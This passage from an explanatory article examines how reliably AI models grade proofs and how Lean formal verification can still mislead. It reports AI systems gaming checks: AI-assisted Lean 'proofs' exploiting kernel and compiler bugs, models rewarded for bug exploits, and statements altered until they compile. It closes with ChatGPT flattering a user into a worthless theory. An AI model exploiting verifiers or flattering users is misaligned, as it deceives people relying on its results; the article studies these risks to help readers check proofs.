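| Llama 4 Maverick | about 98% | 74.8% | 73% | 6% |

Llama 4 Maverick graded proofs about as well as the imaginary lay reader who found 95% of right proofs and 80% of wrong ones convincing. GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers call their strongest grader, still passed more than a third of the wrong proofs. Some of these were nearly right, because a proof with a sound structure but a subtle gap could get 0.75 from the experts and still count as wrong. Such a gap can be fatal to a proof, so these errors still matter to someone who needs the conclusion to be true.

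The researchers tried to make the graders stricter, with little success. The graders were just as lenient when asked for a plain pass or fail. A more demanding marking scheme, which penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them, didn't bring GPT-5.2 Pro's marks any closer to the experts'. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max also tended to give slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, while GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

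The errors varied by subject too. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were 0.36 too high on average. In complex analysis, Grok 4's were 0.15 too low. A model with a good overall record can therefore grade poorly in one field. Newer models may well grade better, but the study predates GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't measure by how much.

### Making the grader justify every step

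A strict step-by-step grader did better on a much smaller test. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) used 21 proofs of First Proof problems, 11 that experts had accepted as correct and 10 that were wrong.

Sun's system writes out each step in more detail and lists what the step depends on. Any result from outside the proof needs its own proof or a precise source, and the system must confirm that the result applies. To call a step flawed, the model must identify a specific error, such as a false statement or an invalid inference, and then re-examine it. The system accepts a proof only when it has verified every step, and rejects it after five rounds in a row without progress.

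Sun ran this system and three simpler graders three times each. The table gives the average number of mistakes per run.

| Grader | Right proofs rejected, of 11 | Wrong proofs accepted, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, single verdict | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Codex 5.4, single verdict with strict instructions | 3.67 | 2 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 2 | 1 |
| Strict step-by-step system | 3 | 0 |

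The last two graders each judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. The strict system is still the better choice for someone planning to act on a proof, because it accepted no wrong ones.

Ten wrong proofs are too few to show that a grader rarely accepts one. A grader that accepts a quarter of all wrong proofs would still reject all ten about 6% of the time, and grading the same ten again adds little evidence.

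The problems and their solutions were also public. Sun discarded and repeated runs whose logs showed exposure to First Proof material, but a model could still have been trained on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when given a simple instruction to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that leaked answers helped it and doesn't treat the result as evidence that the simple instruction works better.

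### Checking one alleged error at a time

OSVerify, the system that found mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints, finds possible errors in one stage and judges them in another (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*). In the first stage, a model reads the whole proof and lists possible errors. It then splits the proof into two parts, splits those again, and looks for errors in each piece with the full proof still in view. In the second stage, a model takes one alleged error at a time and judges 16 times whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. If the model judges any one error serious in enough of those 16 attempts, the system rejects the proof.

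Judging a specific alleged error seems easier than judging a whole proof. When gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, judged whole proofs, it rated a wrong proof as more suspect than a right one in about 68% of pairs. When it judged alleged errors, it ranked a serious error above a minor or imaginary one in about 90% of pairs. The 90% figure is less reliable because GPT-6 Astra, not a human expert, decided which alleged errors were serious.

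The researchers compared OSVerify with a panel of 16 verdicts from the same model, each on the whole proof. They set each system's threshold to reject at most 5% of correct proofs, then counted the wrong proofs that passed. Putnam100 and Hard2Verify contain solutions to competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains solutions to research problems.

| Grader | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
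|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, 16 votes | 62% | 31% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 30% | 15% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with extra training | 10% | 17% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini, 16 votes | 42% | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-5 mini, OSVerify | 17% | 14% | 40% |

The researchers chose fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability. OSVerify let through fewer wrong proofs than voting in every comparison, but it still passed about two in five on the research problems. The Putnam100 figures may overstate its accuracy. The right solutions there are official ones and the wrong ones come from language models, so a grader could partly be recognising the style.

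Nie and colleagues also had to correct the answer key, because five of the 42 Hard2Verify solutions that experts had labelled right turned out to be wrong. One of the five relied on the false claim that if you cut a rectangle into smaller ones, and no three of them share a corner, then every cut runs all the way across the original rectangle. If you cut a square in half horizontally and then cut only the bottom half vertically, the second cut stops in the middle of the square, where only two of the three pieces have a corner.

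### What "one-sided" guarantees

The paper limits one kind of mistake, rejecting correct proofs. This suits a research group with thousands of candidate proofs and a few experts, since the experts will read whatever passes. If 5% of the candidates are correct, an expert with no filter reads an average of 20 proofs to find a correct one. At the FirstProof-Eval rates for gpt-oss-120b, voting would reduce that to about 14 and OSVerify to about 9.

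The 5% limit in the main results isn't a guarantee even on false rejections, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same proofs on which they measured the false rejection rate. To avoid this, in an appendix they took 100 correct solutions to other Putnam problems and set the threshold so that at most one scored above it. If new correct proofs come from the same source as those 100, this method has about a 4% chance of setting a threshold that rejects more than 5% of them.

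Under a limit on rejecting correct solutions, OSVerify rejected 2 of 50 correct solutions and 45 of 58 incorrect ones on the test proofs. Voting could meet the same limit only by rejecting nothing.

The guarantee doesn't limit how many wrong proofs pass, and 13 of the 58 wrong proofs did. It also may not hold for arguments unlike Putnam solutions, such as a model's argument about a pension. A lay user has no expert to read the proofs that pass, so they would want the opposite guarantee, a limit on how many wrong proofs are accepted. Setting that limit would require a large set of proofs known to be wrong, with errors like those in the new proofs. Such a set is hard to assemble because each new model may make different errors.

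### Mistakes that graders share

More votes from one model soon stop helping. Nie and colleagues increased the panel from 16 votes to 64 while keeping the same limit on false rejections, and gpt-oss-120b caught 35.6% of the wrong FirstProof-Eval solutions both times. On Putnam100, the share fell slightly, from 41.4% to 39.7%. Extra votes measure more precisely how likely the model is to reject a proof, but they don't reveal an error it consistently misses.

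Graders that prompt a model in different ways can also make the same mistake. In Sun's study, the three simpler graders, which all ran on OpenAI models, accepted the same flawed proof of First Proof's seventh problem.

Using models from two companies should help, but both may miss the same error. Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify found a mistake in an early draft of a paper on the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory. Human readers had missed it, and so had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro in 12 rounds of review. This is one case, chosen because OSVerify succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate how often such reviews fail.

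The reason to check a proof with a second company's model is that it may miss different errors, not that models favour proofs from their own family. *QEDBENCH* found almost no sign of such favouritism after allowing for the quality of the proofs.

### Why the best of many attempts can still fool its grader

Picking the attempt with the highest mark also selects for errors the grader misses. Suppose 5% of a model's attempts at a hard problem are right, 10% contain an error the grader always misses, and 85% contain an error it catches. The first two groups get full marks. If the system makes 100 attempts and shows you one with full marks, that proof has about a one in three chance of being right. This is much better than 5%, but making 1,000 attempts wouldn't raise it further.

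Every wrong proof that survives this selection contains an error that the grader missed, so running the same grader on the selected proof gives you no new information. The grader's published error rate doesn't apply to that proof either, because it was measured on unfiltered proofs. In the Erdős study, most of the answers that had passed the system's own review were wrong.

As with the lay reader who keeps asking, enough attempts to prove a false statement will probably produce a "proof" that the grader gives full marks. Sending a rejected proof back for repair until the grader accepts it carries a similar risk, because each revision may introduce an error the grader misses.

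### When a grader rejects a right proof

A second model can also reject a correct proof. In *QEDBENCH*, experts judged about 30% of the proofs that DeepSeek-V3 rejected to be correct. One cause may be that specialists skip steps they all know, which the researchers suggest is why several graders were harsher than the experts in complex analysis.

Two of the three correct proofs that Sun's system rejected were for the same problem. As worded, the problem allowed certain numbers to be zero, and the proofs divided by them. Experts assume these numbers are positive, so the system was wrong by their standards, but its objection did reveal an unstated assumption. A user whose own numbers might be zero would want to know about it.

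A widely read example from October 2026 is harder to judge. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about the company's newly released manuscripts. According to *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a reprint of her article for The Conversation, the model's reply described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite as a proof "without a complete expert audit".

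Lee doesn't name the result or describe the fault, so her readers can't tell whether the result still stands. It could be one of the manuscripts OpenAI withdrew, or a sound proof that the model wrongly dismissed. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* notes that OpenAI keeps public changelogs for the collection, so readers could look for a correction if they had a title. The advice about an audit would be sensible for any proof that no expert has read.

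The reliability of such a verdict depends on the share of proofs that are correct. The grader that passes 90% of correct proofs also passes 20% of wrong ones. If half the proofs in a collection are correct, a rejected proof has an 89% chance of being wrong. If 90% are correct, that chance falls to 47%, because the grader will reject slightly more correct proofs than wrong ones.

Writing quality may also be a factor. A senior colleague told Lee that one of the papers was so unintelligible that a journal editor would have rejected it. An unreadable proof can still be correct, and a grader that rejects it without naming a faulty step gives the user no specific step to check.

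### Setting up a second opinion

Use a model from a different company, in a fresh conversation and at its highest reasoning setting. Paste in the original question and the full proof, but leave out who wrote it, whether you believe it and what any other model thought of it. Ask first whether the proof answers the question as worded. Then you could write:

"Find the first step that does not follow. Quote it, explain why it fails, and give an example with numbers if you can. If every step follows, list each outside theorem the proof uses, with its conditions, and show where the proof meets them."

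For a long proof, you can repeat the request for one section at a time, attaching the whole proof each time. If the model reports an error, you can take that report to another fresh conversation and ask whether the error is imaginary, minor or fatal. If the model gave numbers, you may be able to check the error yourself with arithmetic, and an error confirmed this way outweighs any number of reviews that found none.

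If the first model repairs the proof, it's best to treat the new version as a new proof and give it to a grader that hasn't already rejected a draft. It also helps to count the attempts, because a pass on the first attempt is better evidence that the proof is correct than a pass on the ninth.

Based on GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates as a grader, a pass from it multiplies the odds that a proof is right by about 2.4. If the proof had an even chance of being right, one pass raises that chance to about 71%. After a second pass from an equally good grader, the chance is between 71%, if the two make the same mistakes, and 85%, if their mistakes are independent. For a hard question where only one proof in ten is right, one pass raises the chance to about 21%, and two raise it to at most 39%.

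## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

Unlike a model grader, Lean checks every step of a proof by fixed rules. Unless the software has a bug, a proof it accepts shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms the proof uses. However, that statement may not be the claim you had in mind.

### A three-line theorem

The earlier proof about even numbers rests on the equation 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). In Lean, that equation and its proof take three lines:

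```
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat) :
    2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b) := by
  exact (Nat.mul_add 2 a b).symm
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces a and b as any two natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The second line is the statement, which ends at the symbol := and the word "by". The third line is the proof. It takes the rule k × (m + n) = k × m + k × n from Lean's library, substitutes 2, a and b for k, m and n, and swaps the two sides of the equation.

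Lean expands the third line into a fully explicit proof. The kernel then works out what this proof establishes and compares the result with the second line. If someone had typed 4 * (a + b) there, the two would differ and the kernel would reject the proof. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the third line. Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

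Lean also lets people leave a proof unfinished by writing "sorry" in its place. *The Math Is Haunted*, from overreacted, introduces the language with an example of this, using the theorem 2 = 2. The placeholder lets someone work on one part of a long argument before another, but a theorem that depends on it has no complete proof.

Every proof also rests on axioms. Lean has three standard ones. Roughly, they allow a proof to treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, to pick a member of any nonempty collection, and to treat related objects as one object. Users can add more axioms, including false ones. According to the *Axioms* chapter of its manual, Lean tracks which axioms each proof depends on, so anyone can ask for the list.

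Mathlib is a large shared library of definitions and proved theorems, and most mathematical work in Lean builds on it. A proof about prime numbers can take the meaning of "prime" and the known facts about primes from Mathlib. The definitions matter most to an outsider, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs but cannot reject a definition that means something other than its name suggests. Many people use Mathlib's definitions and would probably notice a mistake, but perhaps nobody has read a definition that a model wrote for a single proof.

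### The Riemann Hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, and it implies that the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. Large parts of number theory depend on the assumption that the hypothesis, or a more general version of it, is true.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had posted the Jacobian counterexample four months earlier, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, written with Claude in 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he published no version for human readers because the machine-generated draft was more than 250,000 pages long. Reading it at 20 pages a day would take 34 years. Alpöge credited Claude with the crucial steps and warned that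 his own account of some of them "might make zero sense".

The same article expected the checking to take weeks, but it took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dated November 21, expresses "full confidence" that the proof is correct. It applies four criteria from a blog post of November 12:

1. The statement is right. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted.
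2. The code compiles cleanly. Dozens of people built the whole library without errors, and all of them got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers, some of them by third parties and in different programming languages.

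For the last step, the volunteers first exported the proof as plain data, which can't run programs. Lean code can run programs while it compiles, so malicious code could in principle interfere with a check on the same machine.

Andrew Sutherland, who had worried about the OpenAI results without Lean proofs, ran many of these checks himself. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that he compiled all 175,187 files. One independent checker, nanoda, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in just over three. The proof used only the three standard axioms. Sutherland also checked whether he could use it to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This is a good test of the formal statement because a wrongly worded version would probably not imply them.

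Some of those involved had an interest in the outcome. Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* notes that Anthropic had made its stock market debut the day before Alpöge's announcement. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which endorsed the verification, develops Lean. But anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the checks instead of taking their word for it.

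### What mathematicians still want

When Clubic reported on the proof, several specialists had run it without errors, but none had understood it. The machine check is enough to settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and with it the theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming it, but it doesn't give them the ideas behind the proof. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, as saying that a proof that was both correct and understood would be "something like a Rosetta Stone" between branches of mathematics.

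*Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (Boldt, 2026) argued in August that anyone who reports a result from a language model should supply both a formal proof and a human-written explanation. Alpöge has supplied the formal proof and says he wants to learn the argument and "write it properly". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him admitting that he released the proof "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

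The Riemann Hypothesis is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. According to International Business Times, the institute considers awarding a prize only after a solution has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians generally accept the result. A Lean check may speed up acceptance, but it doesn't replace publication or shorten the wait.

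Clubic reports that at about the same time, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a claimed proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for twelve years without AI. The proof has no Lean version, so it was too early to say whether it was right. Someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true can rely on Alpöge's proof sooner than on Masullo's, even though only Masullo's is readable.

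### How a checked proof can mislead

The most common danger is that the formal statement doesn't match the original claim. The earlier false proof that the sum of two even numbers is always divisible by 4 used the same letter for both numbers. A model that did the same in Lean might write the claim as 2 * a + 2 * a = 4 * a, and Lean would accept a proof of it because that equation is true.

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who think they have a Lean proof, describes cruder versions. Someone can give the name "TheRiemannHypothesis" to a complicated statement that isn't the Riemann hypothesis. They can write down the statement that 2 + 2 = 5 and name it without proving it, or redefine the natural numbers so that a familiar-looking formula means something else. The first criterion catches statements that don't express the claim, and the third catches code that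 proves something other than the statement on display.

Assumptions that can never hold are harder to notice. You can validly deduce anything from a false assumption. One user in the Zulip Chat Archive (2022), a record of discussions among Lean users, assumes that 1 = 2 and proves that 3 = 4. Lean accepts the proof, and the list of axioms is empty because the false assumption is part of the theorem. Real cases are less obvious. For example, a theorem might begin "Let n be an even prime number greater than 2" and conclude that n is divisible by 1,000. The theorem is true but useless because no such n exists.

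Only the first criterion catches this, since the code compiles and every checker accepts it. One test that requires little expertise is to ask the model for an example that satisfies all the assumptions at once, along with a Lean proof that it does. If the model can't produce one, the theorem may not apply to anything.

A placeholder, such as Lean's "sorry", or an added axiom leaves part of the proof missing. Lean's editor marks a proved theorem with blue ticks, but Lean's official guide to validating proofs warns that the ticks appear even if the theorem uses an earlier result that contains a "sorry". The command "#print axioms", followed by the theorem's name, reveals both problems by listing the axioms the proof depends on. Anything listed other than the three standard axioms (propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound) needs an explanation. This check belongs under the fourth criterion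 because a proof that relies on an unjustified axiom isn't a valid proof from the standard axioms.

The second criterion, clean compilation, mainly catches code that has never worked, since models can write plausible Lean that doesn't compile. *Did you prove it?* also asks for a complete project instead of a single file, because Lean and Mathlib change so often that a file on its own may work on one computer and fail on another. The project must also compile the file that contains the main theorem, because otherwise the build can succeed without checking that theorem.

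| Fault | What usually exposes it | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The statement doesn't express the intended claim | A person who compares the statement and its definitions with the claim | Right statement |
| The assumptions can't all be true | A request for an example that satisfies them | Right statement |
| The code has errors, or leaves out the main theorem | A full build | Clean compilation |
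| The code proves a different statement from the advertised one | A comparison tool and a separately written statement | Proves that statement |
| The proof relies on a placeholder or extra axiom | The list of axioms | Valid proof |
| The checking software has a bug | Other checkers, in up-to-date versions | Valid proof |

### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The last fault in the table has happened in practice. The Collatz conjecture is about a step that you apply repeatedly, starting from any positive whole number. If the number is even, you halve it, and if it is odd, you triple it and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that you always reach 1, and nobody has proved or refuted it.

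On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no placeholder, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, later explained why in a postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel left out a check on one part of a certain kind of definition, so a proof could contain an invalid expression there and use it to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

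Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example and reported it on July 28. The developers had a fix ready an hour later. De Moura says the bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's underlying logic. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger it by accident, because the proof had to bypass the part of Lean that normally prepares definitions, which would have caught the invalid expression.

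A week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, also accepted the disproof. Nanoda made the check that the official kernel left out, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still help, as long as people keep them up to date.

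A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had carried over that part of the kernel's design. A second acceptance from a related checker may therefore add little assurance, just as two model graders may share a mistake. Lean (2026) lists independent kernels in several programming languages and notes that disagreements between them expose bugs that a single kernel would not reveal. The Riemann check also included two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. This reduces the doubt but doesn't remove it, because the formal proof assumes standard set theory and somebody has to check it too.

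The Collatz bug was the second kernel bug in a week. On July 22, Lean (2026) had released a fix for another, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That earlier bug didn't affect the check that Lean recommends for proofs from untrusted sources. In its release note for the Collatz bug, Lean (2026) says that this one did, and urges anyone who has to guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

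Lean's guide classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious". The model need not intend to deceive, since a model trained to satisfy the kernel earns the same reward for exploiting a bug as for a sound proof. Stronger models are also finding more bugs, which is worrying until developers fix them, but reassuring afterwards. People can then run old proofs through the repaired checker, which is much quicker than rereading an informal proof.

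For now, such tricks seem easy to spot. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, an account of a wager, one bettor says that everyone who reviewed the Collatz code recognized it as a cheat, and so did Claude. But he is betting his opponent that within a year, a false Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI.

### A sham proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic has published a formal proof of it. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days. Kevin Buzzard, who had led a project to formalise the theorem since 2024, compiled the code himself.

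In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits produced a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepted and that was short enough to fit in a screenshot. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that Lean can evaluate an expression by applying its logical definition or by running faster compiled code. For one text-handling function, the two methods gave different answers in an extreme case. The bogus proof used both answers to derive a contradiction, then deduced Fermat's theorem from it.

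The fault was outside the kernel. When a proof uses compiled code, Lean records the result as an extra axiom, which the kernel accepts like any other. For the sham proof, "#print axioms" listed this axiom along with the three standard ones, so anyone who ran the command would have been warned. Lean's developers fixed the most urgent part of the fault within about three hours of the report, and the rest within five days.

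An extra axiom of this kind doesn't make a proof wrong. Lean's guide says that some well-tested tools use compiled code and are generally trustworthy. But the external checkers can't check such a proof because they have no access to Lean's compiler. The fourth criterion therefore provides little assurance here.

### How often models state the claim correctly

A user is far more likely to meet a formal statement that doesn't match the original than a bug in the checker. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested models on translating 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A translation counted as acceptable if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both rated it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Human reviewers confirmed about 96% of the acceptances they checked, but also found some of the rejected translations faithful.

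The researchers' own system, built on GPT-5.2, could search for material and test its code in Lean. It produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but acceptable translations for only 57.7%. Human reviewers checked all the rejections and confirmed that most were real errors, which amounted to 23.8% of all the statements. Feedback from Lean was part of the cause, because a model that keeps changing a statement until the error messages stop can change what it means. The feedback helped the model get more statements to compile, but nearly half of those additional translations failed the test for faithfulness.

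Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 in a single attempt. The true figures are probably higher, since a closer review found real errors in only 4 of the 54 rejected translations. The reviewers were GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which had written some of the translations. Some of the accepted translations may also be unfaithful, since the judge accepted a few unfaithful ones from the older models.

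Textbook statements are easier to formalize than research statements, because Mathlib already defines most of their terms. In *FormalTCS* (2026), a collection of theorems from theoretical computer science, experts had to revise 31% of the formal statements that models had helped to write, but only 15% of the formal proofs.

A low rate of translation errors can also be misleading, because an unfaithful statement is often easier to prove than the real one. Suppose a model translates 1,000 hard but true claims, gets 50 of the translations wrong, and then finds formal proofs for 10% of the faithful statements (95) and 60% of the unfaithful ones (30). Lean accepts all 125 proofs, but 24% of them don't prove the original claim. These figures are invented, but the Erdős study found a similar effect with informal proofs, where most of the valid answers were to questions Erdős hadn't meant to ask.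 A formal proof that came quickly is therefore more suspect the harder your question is.

### A game-theory claim that Lean would accept

Suppose a painting is worth $20 to you and is being sold in a sealed-bid auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. A language model outputs the claim that bidding $30 is never worse than staying out, along with a Lean proof.

The advice is wrong, because if you win with that bid, you lose $10. But a model might define your gain as the painting's value minus your bid and use natural numbers for both. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 20 − 30 as 0. Under this definition, an overbid never counts as a loss, and the claim is a valid theorem. Its proof compiles, needs no extra axioms, and will pass every checker. The model should have used a number type that includes negatives.

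Other mistakes lie in the wording. In the 2×2 game whose solution was worth 1/7 per round to the row player, Top earned 3 against Left and −1 against Right, while Bottom earned −2 and 1. Compare these two statements:

- For every action of the column player, some action of the row player earns at least 1.
- Some strategy of the row player earns at least 1 on average against every action of the column player.

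The first statement is true, because Top earns 3 against Left and Bottom earns 1 against Right, but it lets the row player choose after seeing the other player's move. The second statement is what "you can guarantee yourself 1 per round" means, and it is false, because the most the row player can guarantee is 1/7. In Lean, the two statements may differ mainly in the order of the symbols ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is").

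A model could also define a mixed strategy as two nonnegative numbers without requiring that they add up to 1. A "strategy" that gives Top a weight of 30 and Bottom a weight of 40 would then earn 3 × 30 − 2 × 40 = 10 against Left and −30 + 40 = 10 against Right. Lean would accept a proof that this strategy guarantees 10 per round, even though the largest payoff in the game is 3.

A theorem can just as easily rest on an impossible assumption. This game has no equilibrium in which neither player randomises, so a theorem that begins "At an equilibrium where neither player randomises" could validly conclude anything, even that the row player wins a million dollars a round.

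You can catch some of these mistakes by testing the definitions on cases you can work out yourself. If Lean gives 0 for your gain when you win the $20 painting with a $30 bid, the definition is wrong. A definition of "mixed strategy" that allows weights of 30 and 40 is also wrong.

Model-written definitions are common in this field. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (2026) proves that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, but leaves zero-sum games, repeated games and games played in turns for later work. Someone who wants to verify advice about a particular kind of game may have to rely on definitions written for that purpose. The existence theorem doesn't help much, because it doesn't show whether a proposed strategy is part of an equilibrium.

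A faithful translation of a game into Lean doesn't guarantee that the game matches real life. In *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, Ramos and Soria (2026) used Lean to analyse tournaments of the Pokémon card game. They treated the choice of deck as a game, based on the results of matches between 14 types of deck. Dragapult was the most popular deck, at 15.5% of the field, but its expected win rate was only 46.7%, and nobody plays it in the equilibrium they computed.

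They point out that Dragapult is "suboptimal" only if the aim is to win a single match. A tournament has several rounds, and players may value consistency. The win rates are also estimates. When the researchers varied them 10,000 times within their margins of error, Dragapult stayed out of the equilibrium in 77.9% of the runs, but the equilibrium contained exactly the same decks in only 2.1%. Lean's check applies only to the exact numbers in the table and does not account for this uncertainty.

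Ramos and Soria write that Lean would reject the claim about Dragapult if any number were mistyped. That seems too strong, because Lean would accept a wrong number if the claim still held with it. Their main results also use compiled code, which they disclose, so those results depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

### Letting software do the translation

Some systems let people write proofs in ordinary language and use Lean to check them. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tested one in an undergraduate linear algebra course. A student types a proof or uploads a photo of it. Language models split it into small steps, translate each step into Lean and try to prove it. The system then translates the Lean version back into English so the student can see how it interpreted each step. Verified steps turn green, and any other step gets an error message.

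None of the students in the 23 study sessions knew enough Lean to write a proof in it. They submitted 137 proofs. Experts judged 56 of them fully correct and found wrong steps in 57. The other 24 contained only correct steps but were incomplete.

The system rejected 15 of the 56 correct proofs (27%), wrongly reporting an error in 11 and calling the other 4 incomplete. Often the prover had failed to find a Lean proof of a true step, which Guo and colleagues expect to happen less with stronger models. They say the system very rarely accepts a whole proof wrongly, but they don't give a rate. If the system caught all 81 flawed or incomplete proofs, a rejected proof still had a 16% chance of being correct.

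The proofs contained 117 wrong steps. The system accepted one of them as written, because it mistook the step for a restatement of something already known and didn't check it. But it translated 22 of the wrong steps unfaithfully. In 12 of these, the main cause was a student's slip that kept the Lean version from compiling, such as multiplying two matrices of incompatible sizes. The model corrected the slip to remove the error. A student might then see a green mark beside the wrong step, with the corrected version next to it.

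Students could spot this by comparing the two versions. They agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps and 87% of the faithful ones. But they tended to look first at the steps with error messages, and sometimes missed an unfaithful step that was marked green. Their confidence in a proof rose when they had confirmed that each translated step matched what they meant, but not much when the whole proof passed.

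Reading the Lean code rarely helped. After a five-minute introduction, 20 of the 23 students got no further information from it. The other three learned something from the comments in the code. One found that a verified step was true only because both sides equaled zero, and another found that the software had proved a step by using the conclusion he was trying to reach.

A layman working alone would probably do worse than these results suggest. The students were taking the course the questions came from, and the researchers had prepared a library of small results for the prover to use. Someone with a new question and no training would find it harder to judge whether a translation means the same as the original.

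### What you can do without an expert

Most of the checks are mechanical. If you can follow instructions for installing software and typing commands, you can build a project, list its axioms and run a second checker. A model can guide you, but you should read the output on your own screen. Building a stranger's project runs their code, so it is safest to use a rented or spare computer that holds nothing private.

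If Mathlib already contains a statement of the theorem, you can satisfy all four criteria this way, because experts have already checked that statement. Mathlib includes famous problems such as the Riemann Hypothesis, but hardly any question about your own auction, loan or pension. For the Lean proofs among OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, someone also had to compare the formal statements with the original problems.

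For a claim that isn't in Mathlib, a reasonable routine is:

1. Ask for the complete Lean project and the name of the main theorem. Ask also for a list of every definition its statement uses, marking those that don't come from Lean or Mathlib.
2. Build the project and make sure that the build includes the main theorem and finishes without errors.
3. List the theorem's axioms. If there are any besides the three standard ones, ask what they are for.
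4. Put the statement in a separate file and run Lean's comparison tool, called comparator, with an up-to-date independent checker.
5. Test the statement. Ask for an example that meets all its assumptions, and try the definitions on cases where you know the answer.
6. Give only the formal statement and its definitions to a model from another company, without your original question, and ask what they mean in plain words. Compare the reply with what you wanted to know.
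7. Ask someone who can read Lean and knows the subject whether the statement says what you think it says.

The sixth step will reveal some mismatches, but the second model may read the statement the way its author intended and miss its literal meaning. You can't do the seventh step yourself. *Did you prove it?* treats a Lean expert's confirmation as necessary for verifying any theorem that Mathlib doesn't state. The expert has to read only the statement and the definitions behind it, which may fit on a page even when the proof runs to millions of lines.

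## What should a model tell a user who cannot check?

Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, and Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, each got a surprising piece of mathematics from ChatGPT. Brooks's was worthless, while Price's settled a conjecture that had been open for about sixty years. Neither man could tell by reading the mathematics whether it was any good.

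### Three weeks of "chronoarithmics"

Brooks had used ChatGPT for a couple of years on everyday questions, such as whether his dog would die from eating shepherd's pie (interview carried by Michigan Public, 2026). On May 6, 2025, after watching a video about pi with his son, he began a conversation with ChatGPT that Milton (2026) quotes in *Man vs. Machine*. Brooks suggested that numbers might change over time. Within 36 messages, ChatGPT was comparing his remarks to ideas that leading thinkers in physics were "only beginning to whisper".

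The theory soon had a name, chronoarithmics, and code meant to solve the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. Brooks had no training in computing and didn't know what the code did. After nine days he was writing, on ChatGPT's advice, to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police to warn them that his theory could break the encryption that protects banks and governments.

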